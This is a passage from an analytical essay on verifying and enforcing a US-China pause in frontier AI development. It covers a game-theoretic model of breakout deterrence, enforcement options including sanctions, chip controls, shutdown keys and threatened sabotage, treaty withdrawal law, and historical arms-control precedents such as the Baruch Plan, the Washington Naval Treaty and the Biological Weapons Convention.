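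Gan turns this probability into a rate of monitoring. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a country that was cheating, and *w* the response window in months. If findings arrive at random, the chance of none within the window is e^(−*mw*). A breakout does not pay if

3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5, so

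*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

The cost of monitoring doesn't appear here because each country pays it in advance, whether or not it cheats. With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, which means a country that cheats would go about 31 months on average before a finding. Although that is much longer than the window, the chance of a finding within 12 months is 32%, which is enough to deter cheating.

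Monitoring also can't be so burdensome that either country refuses to join. In the model, each country gains 1.5 from the pause and loses 27*m* to monitoring. It will join only if the loss is no greater than the gain, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

Both conditions hold only if 0.383/*w* is at most 0.0556, which requires a window *w* of at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the countries could still deter a breakout, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

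### Why the window shrinks

The window is 12 months at the start because the follower needs that long to catch a leader that has stopped. A pause freezes both countries' models but not the growth of their data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. This doubles a country's research capacity only once a year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A secret project that starts in month 24 therefore has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, although its models are no better.

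The gap between the two countries' AI models hasn't changed by month 24, but the follower can now close it in 5.74 months. The time falls by less than three-quarters because much of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and in the model extra chips don't speed up that spread.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
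|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the pause is still slightly better than racing at month 18 but worse at month 24. The window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9.

A treaty that set one detection standard for the whole pause could therefore fail even if inspectors met that standard. For example, a follower that began a breakout in month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months. If the standard gave inspectors a year to find a breakout, they could meet it by finding this one after ten months, when the follower would already have caught up. Either the standard has to tighten over time or the leader has to be free to restart earlier.

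Another remedy is to slow the growth of computing power, which Gan takes as given. In his model, the window would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing. If compute instead doubled every three months, the pause would be worthwhile only until month 10.9. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a power to limit chip production, and keeping the window from shrinking may be a stronger reason for that power than any effect on declared training runs.

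### What moves the date

| Change to the model | Pause worth its cost until |
|---|---:|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | month 25.5 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, not 81% | month 2.5 |
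| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | month 12.4 |
| The leader would get 60% of control, not half | month 2.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months. The pause in the model lasts 36 months. From month 31.8, a new breakout could not succeed before the leader restarts on schedule, so the calculation no longer applies.

How long a pause can work depends heavily on how fast the leader can respond to cheating. If the leader needs two months to restart, the workable pause is eight months shorter. Moving AI researchers into safer fields, as Scher and colleagues propose, makes a halt harder to reverse. This helps if each country worries that the other will restart too easily, but it also slows the response that is supposed to deter cheating.

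Shared safety research is a cheaper way to extend the pause. The follower would promise to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors would check this along with everything else. In the model's simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in his payoffs, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears only if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

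A more equal rival makes an agreement harder, because its own research doesn't slow as it closes the gap. A follower that does more of its own research catches up in 7.6 months when 41% of its initial progress comes from the leader. If none does, it catches up in six months, and the agreement can't start. But even with a follower that has as much compute as the leader, an agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much.

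If the two countries have equally good models, whichever one breaks out is ahead immediately. The time the other has to respond then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, a pause can't start.

This leaves a wide range of possibilities for the United States and China. The model's follower trails the leader by the upper end of Bessent's estimate of the American lead. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American ideas. The model's 81% comes from its assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up.

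### When breaking out alone is too dangerous

Gan's payoffs also imply a threshold that he does not calculate. If *r* is the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone, the payoff from a breakout is 5(1 − *r*) − 0.8. Gan sets *r* at 20%. At 34%, the payoff is 2.5, the same as for mutual restraint. Above 34% it is lower, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

With the 40% risk he assigns to a race, a breakout yields 2.2 and waiting yields 0.4. A country then does better by pausing if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will pause too. Monitoring would still be useful, but to reassure each country that its rival is pausing rather than to deter a breakout, and each would have a reason to help the other's inspectors.

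The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, a lone breakout stops being attractive only when its risk passes 43%, which is higher than the assumed risk of a race. If control is worth 2, a breakout and mutual restraint are both worth 1.6 even at the original 20% risk. In a model by RAND, an American research institute, a state's decision to accelerate also depends on how it weighs the benefits of being first against the risks.

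Deterrence depends on how high leaders believe the risk is. Trump presumably puts it well below 34%, whatever his scientists think. Joint research on loss of control could therefore help prevent cheating even if it produced no new way to detect it. But research that made a lone breakout look safer would encourage cheating, unless it also made mutual restraint safer.

### How far to trust the model

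Gan says that his values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and he chose the cost of monitoring as an illustration. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast for a real treaty, although the window shrinks in every version he tries where it starts open.

His payoffs also assume milder risks than the AI scenario he uses in the rest of the model. In that scenario, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breakout would then do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the pause is worthwhile from then until month 10.4. Something other than this threat would have to deter cheating in the first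 six months.

In a lower-risk version of the scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart the race works from the first day. But the countries gain so little from restraint that they would pay for monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if it cost half as much. The threat is therefore most useful when a race is dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that nobody would resume it.

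Even under conditions where a pause can hold, racing by both countries is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too, however good the monitoring. The two governments would therefore need to persuade each other that they intend to comply, as well as agree on inspections.

Deterrence also leaves a large chance of failure. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting this to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for would catch only 49% of breakouts in time. A government that calculates as the model assumes would still comply, but one that misjudges the odds or values winning more than its rival supposes might not. Defence ministries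 are unlikely to base their plans on odds like these.

The model's monitoring cost includes the resources used for inspections but not the harm from secrets that inspectors might learn, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. If losing secrets harmed each country as much as spending those resources does, the monitoring cost would double and the pause could never begin.

The model assumes that every finding is true. In practice, an inspector could mistake permitted work for a breakout, and the leader might then restart the race needlessly. More frequent monitoring would probably lead to more such mistakes. The model also covers only one round of decisions, and Gan acknowledges that repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, since each country would have more future benefits to lose.

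Finally, the model treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen AI models, but in the underlying scenario the follower's lead may not last. Even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited all 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower gains only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to win a military advantage. Otherwise, the leader has much more time to respond than the model allows.

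### Responses against members and outsiders

In the model, the only penalty is a return to racing. The United States and China could use other penalties against each other, and would need some of them against countries outside the agreement.

| Response | Against the United States or China | Against an outsider | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting development | Believable if racing beats waiting | Poor, because it ends the pause for everyone | A full race |
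| Sanctions | Costly, because the target can retaliate | Stronger if the outsider depends on trade | A trade war |
| Chip denial | Too slow for a breakout on installed chips | Strong if the outsider can't make its own | Smuggling and a rival chip industry |
| Jointly held shutdown keys | Fast at declared sites, but no penalty by itself | None, unless its chips have the keys | One side uses its key in another dispute |
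| Sabotage | Causes delay, with an uncertain deterrent effect | Easier against a weak state | War |

The United States or China could restart AI development without anyone's permission, whereas either could veto a joint penalty under Scher and colleagues' treaty. But restarting makes little sense when a third country cheats, because the two would resume their own race over someone else's breakout. Scher and colleagues expect that a pause between the two countries without global enforcement would fail once the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

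### Sanctions and chip denial

The model can be used to estimate roughly what sanctions would add. Suppose that a country whose secret breakout is discovered faces sanctions as well as a race, and that the sanctions lower its payoff from 1.0 to 0.5. The critical window then falls to 5.4 months, and the pause remains worthwhile until almost month 26, about as long as with shared safety research. This assumes that the sanctions are certain and cost nothing to impose.

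Neither assumption fits a dispute between the United States and China. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China controls roughly 70% of the global rare earth supply and has already answered American pressure with its own export controls. It adds that supply chains rerouted around American tariffs. To be deterred, each government would have to believe that the other would accept this damage over a breakout it might not be able to prove publicly.

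Sanctions are more plausible against a state that is reluctant to join. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could attract nearly all other states through their influence and benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions only where these aren't enough. A state that trades heavily with both countries would find joint sanctions hard to escape.

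Announcing penalties in advance may help deter a secret breakout. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if a state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. A detailed and largely classified policy would guide officials, while a shorter public statement would be deliberately less specific. The proposal covers theft and sabotage, not breaches of a pause, but theft could also eliminate the response window, because a follower that stole the leader's best model would close the gap without doing any research.

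Denying chips works best before a breakout, because a country that already has enough chips for a secret project can finish it long before a ban on new deliveries matters. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower lengthens it to 14.9. Better security at the leader's laboratories may therefore help as much as chip controls. Gan does not estimate the cost of either measure.

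A ban by all the main suppliers would be much harder for an outsider without its own chip industry to overcome. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, write that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared projects. That argument holds while the declared projects are still advancing, as they are for much of Plan A. In a full halt, even a slow covert project would eventually overtake them, so enforcers would have to find and stop it.

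### Jointly held shutdown keys

The parties could also design the chips so that large clusters stop working unless both governments regularly renew their permission, each using its own digital key. If one government found a violation, it could refuse to renew and stop the work within days, without restarting its own programme.

An agreement that can stop a breakout may still fail to deter one. If the shutdown simply restored the pause, a country that tried to cheat would get 3.2 if it succeeded and 2.5 if it failed, minus whatever it had spent on the attempt. Complying also gets it 2.5, so it would have little reason not to try. To deter it as well as a race does, the agreement would have to add a penalty worth 1.5, such as sanctions or the loss of chips.

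A government could also misuse its shutdown key in a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs, withholding permission and cutting off hospitals and businesses that depend on the other country's data centres. The designers could discourage this by making each refusal shut down both countries' clusters. They could also let chips keep running existing models while blocking new training, if the chips could reliably distinguish the two. Even once tamper-resistant keys exist, they would not shut down a secret site full of older chips.

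### Threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent that doesn't require a treaty. They expect states to threaten to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would start with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that something like this may happen by default, and that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

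Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation afterwards. The attacker's identity therefore matters less, since a state may hold back if it expects somebody to sabotage its project.

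Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason not to try. The same objection applies to shutdown keys. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated, escalating interference would still slow the project, force the state to spend heavily on protection and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to gain time, but it partly gives up the claim that the threat alone would be enough.

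The two sides also disagree about when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis argues that this might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could use inspections to set earlier red lines. They also think a somewhat vague line can still deter, as with American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. But AI developers already use their models for much of their research, so a state could approach full automation gradually, and its rival would have to decide which step justified an attack.

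In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat of attack is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without using nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other obsessively for a danger that is hard to recognise, and might attack because of a misunderstanding. A state might also race faster, hoping to become strong enough to prevent an attack before its rival could launch one.

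Protecting data centres makes this problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile strikes, which would risk nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protections that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But the same protections keep out thieves and terrorists. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, or whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets in a war.

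Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI, and protect their societies against misuse and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and many of its advantages to take years to become usable. If he is right, a short lead is worth less and a breakout is less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race or restricting its pace. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing some AI infrastructure, but this would make a pause harder to verify because inspectors need to know where the chips are.

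Hendrycks and Khoja think threats of sabotage could lead to formal agreements, because states under pressure would have a reason to accept inspections. In a US-China pause, sabotage would be more useful against an outsider than between the two members. Together they could first offer a small country benefits for joining, then impose sanctions. If those failed, they could probably disable its only large data centre with a cyberattack. Attacking a nuclear-armed state such as Russia would be far more dangerous, even if its AI programme were small.

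## How long an agreement lasts and how parties leave it

A government may refuse to join an agreement it can't leave, especially when nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five years. But if it can leave whenever it likes, its promise to pause AI development won't reassure a rival. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes exit clauses as a kind of insurance. States that can get out of a bad deal are more willing to join and to accept demanding terms, and if they change their minds they can leave openly instead of cheating. However, members have less reason to invest in complying if they fear that their partners will leave.

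States rarely withdraw from treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral agreements in Helfer's data for 1945 to 2004, only 191 lost a member through withdrawal. When one state leaves a multilateral treaty, the other members normally stay bound, whereas a treaty between two states ends. An AI treaty with many members would need a different rule, because China would be unlikely to keep pausing AI development if the United States left.

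### When to relax the limits

A pause can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a party withdraws. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke looks for terms that make the first outcome more likely. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have capped the compute used to train a model, and that some states outside the agreement have some ability to build frontier AI, though less than the members. A relaxation condition is an event that raises the cap, and a termination condition is one that ends the agreement. The earlier treaties Finke examined, on subjects from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, don't define when their goals would be met. They mainly set rules for states that want to leave before then.

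Finke judges possible conditions by accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of importance. A condition is accurate if it reflects the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy its wording without making AI safer. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves a way out for a state whose view of AI changes. It is verifiable if all parties can tell when someone has met it, and it has precedent if earlier agreements have used it successfully. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A president who calls warnings of catastrophe a hoax would probably put sovereignty first.

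The ratings in the table are Finke's own. He rates precedent for an agreement with no end date as low in one place and medium in another.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | Medium | High | Low | Low or medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety, judged by experts or by solved problems | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
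| Joint development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

If the agreement has no end date, its members can end it only by unanimous consent. The United States, for example, could then preserve its lead by refusing to end the freeze after the danger had passed.

A fixed term is easy to check, but a developer that expects no renewal can spend the last year preparing a huge training run. Companies would also know when to lobby.

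A council of experts could compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments would be tempted to appoint experts who already shared their views, and many of the best-qualified candidates work for companies that want the limits lifted. Finke also expects some governments to disagree with the council about the relative weight of risks such as unemployment and rogue AI. They might then regard its decision as a loss of sovereignty.

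The parties could instead list safety problems that researchers must solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Researchers might have to prove that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, fully explain a capable model's outputs using the concepts it relies on, or build a model that withstands determined attempts to misuse it. Finke cites a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a model, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A developer could therefore meet a poorly written condition by choosing the easier test.

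The parties could also relax the limits once they had set up a joint AI project, which would reduce the pressure to race. But if a particular state had to join the project before the limits could be relaxed, that state could demand concessions for joining or keep the limits in place by staying out.

A condition that lifted the limits after a period without AI incidents would be the easiest to sabotage, since anyone who wanted the limits to stay could stage an incident. A few years without incidents under a cap would also be poor evidence that development without the cap was safe.

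### Finke's five-year plan

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that limits AI and creates an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing those limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties can't agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses this order because AI develops much faster, setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later.

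This is a sensible way to handle a question that nobody can answer today, but its default is risky because an extension needs agreement. A state that wants to race can end the agreement by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, the world would have about a thousand times as much after five years. An agreement that lapsed then would release far more computing power than the parties had when they signed. The parties could reduce this danger by making the two-year extension automatic unless they all agreed to end it, though some states might then refuse to sign.

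### Whether four months' notice is enough

Under Finke's plan, a state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind an outsider that acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to train larger models before the outsider could catch up. When Finke wrote, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre was 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility had taken about four, and he based the notice period on the shorter figure.

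A four-month notice period is shorter than most. It falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed. Helfer gives six and twelve months as the most common periods.

xAI says it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with a former factory, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Construction usually takes much longer. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the average wait for power alone in the United States is four years. If an outsider had to build a gigawatt site from nothing, members could probably accept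 a one-year notice period.

The calculation changes if compute has accumulated during the pause, as it could under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows chip production to continue. An outsider could then switch a working data centre to training without building anything. The treaty's limit is 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100s running at half speed would reach in about 28 hours. If members had to wait four months before responding, they could be far too late.

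For the members that want to stay, however, four months may be too short a warning. Suppose the follower gives notice and secretly starts a breakout the same day, while the leader keeps its promise until the notice ends. On Gan's assumptions, a follower that starts two years into the pause catches up in 5.7 months, which leaves the leader 1.7 months to respond after the notice ends. From about month 33 of the pause, the follower would catch up before the notice ended. Five years in, which is longer than the pause Gan models, the same assumptions give a catch-up time of about one month.

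No single notice period solves both problems. It might be better to combine a longer notice period, perhaps a year, with a right to suspend the limits immediately if inspectors find a breach or an outsider starts a prohibited training run. Inspectors would have to stay until the last day of the notice period, since otherwise nobody would know whether the departing state had already begun prohibited training.

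Scher and colleagues propose stricter terms, under which a state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would remove the danger from accumulated chips if states complied, but a state leaving in order to race would have no intention of handing them over, and one leaving because an outsider was catching up would be disarming itself. Scher and colleagues say they know of no earlier treaty with withdrawal terms this strict. They also suggest putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew, though the host would then need protection from both sides.

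### The law of leaving a treaty

The main rules come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). The United States has signed but never ratified it. Helfer considers it an open question whether the convention's rules on exit also bind states as customary law.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the convention's drafters, wanted disarmament treaties without an exit clause to continue indefinitely, but the drafters disagreed over his list of treaty types and settled on the vaguer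 wording of Article 56. An AI treaty without an exit clause would therefore probably lead to a legal dispute when a state tried to leave, and might not prevent the state from leaving.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must remove an essential basis of the state's consent and radically transform its remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely such change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a pause today would foresee that one. A state that wants to be able to leave for this reason should have the treaty include a clause allowing it.

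If one side commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the other to end or suspend it. Under Article 65, it must notify the other side and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of "special urgency". A secret training run would probably qualify, but the parties could avoid an argument by writing a faster procedure into the treaty.

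Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must explain what those events are, but Helfer notes that such treaties generally let the state itself judge whether they justify withdrawal. Finke rates this kind of withdrawal clause high on sovereignty and low on accuracy and verifiability.

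A state can also revoke its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so it can threaten to leave as a bargaining tactic. Helfer gives the example of the United States, which left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, then rejoined. This tactic would be more dangerous in an AI pause, because the other side would start preparing to race as soon as it received the notice.

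### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The extraordinary-events clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw after giving three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect sites it had not seen before. North Korea suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, according to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*.

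North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice but has no rule for pausing one and resuming it ten years later. If North Korea had to restart the notice period, the earliest it could leave was 10 April. That date passed without a Security Council statement because China and Russia blocked one, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

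The dispute over whether North Korea had validly withdrawn from the NPT also affected inspections. Its inspection agreement with the IAEA lasted only while it was a party to the treaty, as the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains. If the withdrawal was valid, the inspectors had lost their legal right to return. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after each test. North Korea's status was still an issue for the treaty's members in 2010, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). The United States and some other governments consider it still bound by the treaty.

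Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the right to leave the NPT was never absolute. The treaty's drafters borrowed the exit clause from the 1963 test ban treaty but added a duty to give the Security Council reasons for leaving. When Brazil complained that this limited the right to leave, the Soviet negotiator agreed and defended the limit. On this reading, the Council could delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatened peace. But the Council could not use this power against the United States or China, because each has a veto.

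A German proposal from 2004 would be more useful for AI. Under it, nuclear equipment and technology that a state had acquired through its NPT membership would stay under inspection even if the state left the treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty already has obligations that outlast membership, since it continues to apply to existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri 2023). Under an AI treaty, chips that a state had obtained as a member could likewise stay under inspection after it left. The state might still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did, but that would break the treaty and give the other members grounds to respond immediately.

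### Leaving a declaration

A voluntary declaration has no rules on how long it lasts or how parties leave it unless its signatories add them. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes legal limits on ending an agreement as central to what makes it binding. A state that has signed a declaration can stop following it without giving notice or reasons, and the other signatories may not realise for some time. The United States and China could close their AI incident channel this way, and the six companies that signed the White House accord don't have to give notice before leaving it either.

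A treaty's exit rules can delay a state's departure even when they can't prevent it. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but members could not withdraw during its first three years and then had to give a year's notice. The United States therefore remained a member until November 2020. Signatories can adopt a notice period without a treaty. Washington and Beijing could promise each other 60 days' warning before suspending the incident channel, and keep it open during that time. Neither could enforce the promise, but keeping it would require almost nothing of them.

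## Why agreements between rivals have held or failed

Notice periods affect how a state leaves an agreement but are rarely the reason it wants to leave. Earlier agreements between rivals broke down because nobody would disarm first, because a member cheated or grew dissatisfied, or because a new government disliked the terms. Unlike five such failures, the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked for about twenty years before it too failed.

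### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered to give them up. His speech to a United Nations commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and license and inspect the rest. Cheating would be easier to spot because any dangerous plant the authority didn't run would be illegal. Baruch also wanted swift punishments that no great power could veto. He estimated that a state seizing one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

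The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once this system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bombs first and discussing enforcement afterwards. He also refused to weaken the veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

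The Soviet position moved slightly. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council's system, where he had a veto. On 31 December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could block them in the Security Council.

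A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find so many causes of failure that removing one would hardly have mattered. They add that the American administration had also lost hope by mid-1946.

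### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The ratio for the three largest navies, those of the United States, Britain and Japan, was 5:5:3. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

Japan accepted a smaller share of warships than the United States because it expected to lose a naval arms race. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes naval officials in Tokyo, who advised their minister, Katō Tomosaburō, during the talks that Japan could not compete with the United States in numbers of ships. Katō thought the ratio would usefully constrain two stronger powers. Another admiral, Katō Kanji, wanted at least 70% of the American total and declared that war with America had begun that day.

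The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 seemed to work very well for about five years, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. Governments scrapped ships and cut naval budgets. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed that gap. Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to get it approved, and six weeks later a gunman shot him. Opponents of naval limits then drove their rivals out of the Japanese navy's leadership.

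The economic case for limits had also weakened. In the 1920s governments expected naval cuts to promote prosperity, but by the mid-1930s spending on warships was helping their economies recover. Japan now demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones. In December 1934 its ambassador, Saito, said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio and had invited the other powers to end the treaty together. The Japanese government called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" in a statement reported in *Full Security*.

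Japan left lawfully by giving the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, accepted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

Costlow argues that the treaty made war more likely, because hopes of further limits delayed American and British rearmament and gave Japan a reason to strike before they caught up. This is at most part of the explanation, because money was also short during the Depression, and President Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships while the treaty was still in force.

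### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also allows members to keep germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look much alike.

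The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for more than a decade. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended without including Russia's military laboratories.

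*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states usually enforce arms control by reciprocity: if one side breaks the rules, the other stops obeying them too. That threat had little force in the case of biological weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. It didn't restart its programme even after it learned of the Soviet Union's violations.

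The convention has 189 parties, and none has ever used its right to withdraw, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A party that secretly violates it has good reason to stay, since leaving would attract attention.

### The Kyoto Protocol

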